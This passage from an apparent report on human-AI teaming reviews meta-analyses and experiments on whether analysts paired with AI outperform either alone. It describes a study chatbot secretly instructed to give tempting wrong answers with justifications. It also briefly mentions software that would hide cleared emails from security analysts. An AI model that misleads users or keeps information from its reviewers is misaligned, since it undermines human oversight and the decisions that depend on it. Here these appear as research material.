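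On average, people with AI help beat people without it by 0.64 (augmentation), which would be 6.4 points on that test. But they did 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

| Comparisons | Number | Pair against person alone | Pair against the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
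| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

When the person alone outperforms the AI alone, the last two columns show the same comparison. Their figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models.

In decision tasks scored by accuracy, human-AI pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 44% of comparisons, though some of those wins were probably luck. The result depended most on which party was better alone. Pairs usually outperformed the person when the person was better, and did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

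One set of experiments shows this clearly because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still below the AI's score. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

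Human-AI combinations also did better in creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, than in decision tasks, where they chose from a set of options or gave a number. This difference was statistically significant, though the gain in creation tasks could itself be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that people can leave to the software. If so, drafting an intelligence report may suit a human-AI pair better than judging whether a photograph shows a missile launcher, though only 34 comparisons support this.

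### The 2026 update

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, an update to their meta-analysis that covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. It describes a set of AI agents that carry out the meta-analysis and repeat it as new studies appear. The agents started from 1,759 records and followed citations to and from every paper they accepted, which produced 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after looking for and reading the full texts. From these 420 they extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

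The agents run on OpenAI models. Another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage but rightly call this only a sanity check, because a small sample can easily fail to include wrongly discarded papers. If the screening agent had wrongly discarded 2% of the papers it rejected, about 260 papers that deserved a full reading would be missing, and a random sample of 30 rejected papers would more likely than not contain none of them.

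The results resemble those of 2024. People with generative AI outperformed people without it (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks this loss to −0.20, so it seems real but its size is uncertain.

The second result comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments. The update did not require papers to score the AI alone, and nearly nine in ten experiments didn't report a usable score for it. Most of this research therefore measures augmentation without an AI-only comparison, as the Bundeswehr experiment on document analysis did. The benefit to people may also be overstated, because smaller experiments in both meta-analyses reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished.

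The 2024 analysis gave some reason to hope that researchers were learning to design better human-AI pairs. The pairs' average performance relative to the better of the human or the AI alone rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023, although the 2023 figure could easily be zero. The update's average was negative, which gives no sign that this improvement continued with generative AI.

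### Why trust alone cannot produce synergy

A small calculation shows how a person working with a useful AI system can do worse than the system would alone. In this example, the person and the AI each choose between two answers. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

Both are right in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of cases, and both are wrong in 4.5%. They disagree in the other 36%. The AI is right in 25.5% of all cases while the person is wrong, and the person is right in 10.5% while the AI is wrong. When they disagree, let $p$ be the probability that the person sides with the AI if it is right, and $q$ the probability that the person sides with it if it is wrong. The pair's accuracy is then

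$$0.595 + 0.255\,p + 0.105\,(1-q).$$

| How the person settles disagreements | $p$ | $q$ | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI 70% of the time, whoever is right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 80.5% |
| Sides with the AI 90% of the time, whoever is right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 83.5% |
| Always sides with the AI | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| Sides with the AI more often when it is right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 85.15% |
| Tells right from wrong perfectly | 1 | 0 | 95.5% |

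In the first three rows, the person trusts the AI to some degree but can't tell when it is right, so the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of 70% and 85%. More trust moves it towards the AI's score but never past it.

To beat the AI, the person has to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. Over 1,000 cases, the person with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ discards 51 correct AI answers and corrects about 52 or 53 wrong ones, which leaves a gain of one or two cases. In general, the pair beats the AI only if

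$$\frac{1-q}{1-p} > \frac{0.255}{0.105} \approx 2.4.$$

The person must therefore be at least 2.4 times as likely to reject a wrong AI answer as a right one. The AI is right in most disagreements, so a careless override is more likely to do harm than good.

Assuming independent errors is generous, because an analyst and a tool that read the same misleading report may well make the same mistake. If they were both wrong in 9% of cases instead of 4.5%, with the same individual accuracies, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ would give only 83.8%. The person would be right in fewer disagreements, and so would have fewer chances to correct the AI.

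As with forecasts, people and AI can gain more from working together when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the result. Combining several people with several models gave the best results. The research used written cases rather than real patients.

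### The Wharton study of deference

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School measured how people treat right and wrong AI answers. They ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

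Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In the first experiment, people who could consult it did so on just over half the puzzles. They then followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

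Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. The name overstates some of the evidence, because people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who followed a wrong answer would have made the same tempting mistake without the AI. The 92.7% and 79.8% figures are therefore not the formula's $p$ and $q$, which count only disagreements. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people's results with their unaided results.

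Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring to the AI may be rational on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate, and Shaw and Nave agree. In the two-choice example, a person who always followed the AI would do better than one who overrode it at random. Participants had no warning that this chatbot was unusually unreliable, and may have trusted it because similar tools had served them well.

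The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they liked. The limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when the chatbot was wrong. Under the limit, these users' accuracy with a correct chatbot was therefore 38.7 percentage points higher than unaided accuracy.

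However, the time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it, even though they did better on the puzzles when they had more time. This suggests that longer reviews will help a targeting staff only if reviewers use the time to work out their own answer or look at other evidence. But the puzzles were far easier to check than a target, because everything needed to solve them was on the screen.

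### Testing the remedies

Researchers and designers have proposed several ways to help people tell good advice from bad.

**Explanations.** Explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. Pairs fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.25 when the AI explained its output and by 0.21 when it did not. AutoAnalysis links explanations to larger gains over people alone but reports no link to synergy. The formula suggests one way this could happen. If an explanation makes people side with the AI in 90% of disagreements instead of 70%, whether or not the AI is right, the pair's accuracy rises from 80.5% to 83.5%. This increases the gain over the person alone, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone. An explanation can produce synergy only if it helps people recognize the AI's wrong answers.

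**Displayed confidence.** Pairs fell short by 0.12 when the AI displayed its confidence and by 0.29 when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. In principle, confidence scores should help by showing people where to intervene. Suppose the AI in the two-choice example is confident in 75% of cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 55% of the rest. If a person decides only the uncertain cases and is right in 70% of them, overall accuracy rises from 85% to 88.75%. But if those cases are also hard for people, and the person is right in only 55% of them, accuracy stays at 85%. A team would need to measure how well its analysts do on the cases where the AI is uncertain.

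People who have to write down their own answer before they see the AI's can't simply adopt the AI's answer without thinking. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that design features of this general kind can reduce overreliance. But less reliance helps only if people mostly drop the bad advice. Suppose the rule reduces $q$, the rate at which people accept wrong advice, from 0.5 to 0.3. If $p$, the rate at which they accept correct advice, falls only from 0.8 to 0.75, the pair reaches 86.0% accuracy. If $p$ falls to 0.7 because people defend their first answer too stubbornly, the pair reaches 84.7% and is again worse than the AI.

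Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment answered before seeing the advice, but no group saw the advice at the start, so the results can't show whether answering first helped. Even if requiring analysts to answer first didn't improve accuracy, it would leave a record of what they thought before they saw the output. An agency needs that record to find where analysts disagreed with the output and to calculate $p$ and $q$.

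The software can decide some cases and pass the rest to a person, rather than having a person review everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance.

| Experiment | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sorts images between itself and a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Therapists correct the software's analysis of a patient, and it makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
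| Software drafts a summary and a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

In the first experiment, the software had learned to predict how a person would classify each image. It classified an image itself when it was more confident in its own answer than in the person's, and left the rest to the person. This avoids the problem of $p$ and $q$ because the person never has to judge the AI's answer. In the third experiment, people would have done better writing the summaries themselves, perhaps because seeing the drafts changed what they wrote.

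The average gain over the better party was 0.22, but with only four effect sizes the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. AutoAnalysis also found that combinations did better relative to the better party when people and AI divided the work. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

Splitting cases between people and software has a drawback in intelligence work, because nobody checks the cases the software handles alone, such as the cleared emails that Bono would hide from security analysts.

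**Rewards and feedback.** In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Of these remedies, this one most clearly improved people's ability to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

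As a rough illustration, if these rates applied to disagreements in the two-choice example, the pair's accuracy would rise from 83.9%, which is below the AI's, to 87.5%, which is above it. But people who received rewards and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The Wharton experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a later study in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy only from 9% to 16%, well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. The task was different, but this is a reason to suspect that feedback produced much of the effect in the Wharton experiment. Analysts rarely get such feedback at work, but training could provide it by using past cases with known answers.

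### Trained analysts and newer systems

Most of these participants were not intelligence analysts, and lay people may give up more easily on an unfamiliar puzzle than professionals would on a report with their name on it. But expertise alone does not seem to produce synergy. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.23, whether or not the participants were experts. Analysts are more likely to add something when they are better at the task than the tool or, as the Patriot shootdowns suggest, have information it lacks.

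The systems have also changed, so the effect sizes may be a poor guide to current tools. The 2024 meta-analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. The 2026 update covers newer ones, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind the best of 2026.

The same arithmetic makes it harder for a person to improve on the AI as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI in the two-choice example were right 97% of the time, a person who was right 70% of the time would have to reject its wrong answers at about 14 times the rate of its right ones to improve on it. Rejecting every wrong answer and no right ones would add only 2.1 percentage points.

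But average accuracy can understate a person's value. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth keeping in the process if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. In targeting, most people would want to keep a reviewer who stopped one strike on a school, even if that reviewer also wrongly rejected ten valid targets and so lowered the accuracy score.

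Agents are the hardest systems to compare with those in the experiments. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that it is often unclear which findings from earlier, more limited systems apply to AI that plans and revises its own actions. The formula assumes that a person sees one answer and accepts or rejects it. An agent also chooses what to read, and a bad choice can make its assessment wrong. An analyst may agree with every sentence of that assessment without having had a chance to reject the choice.
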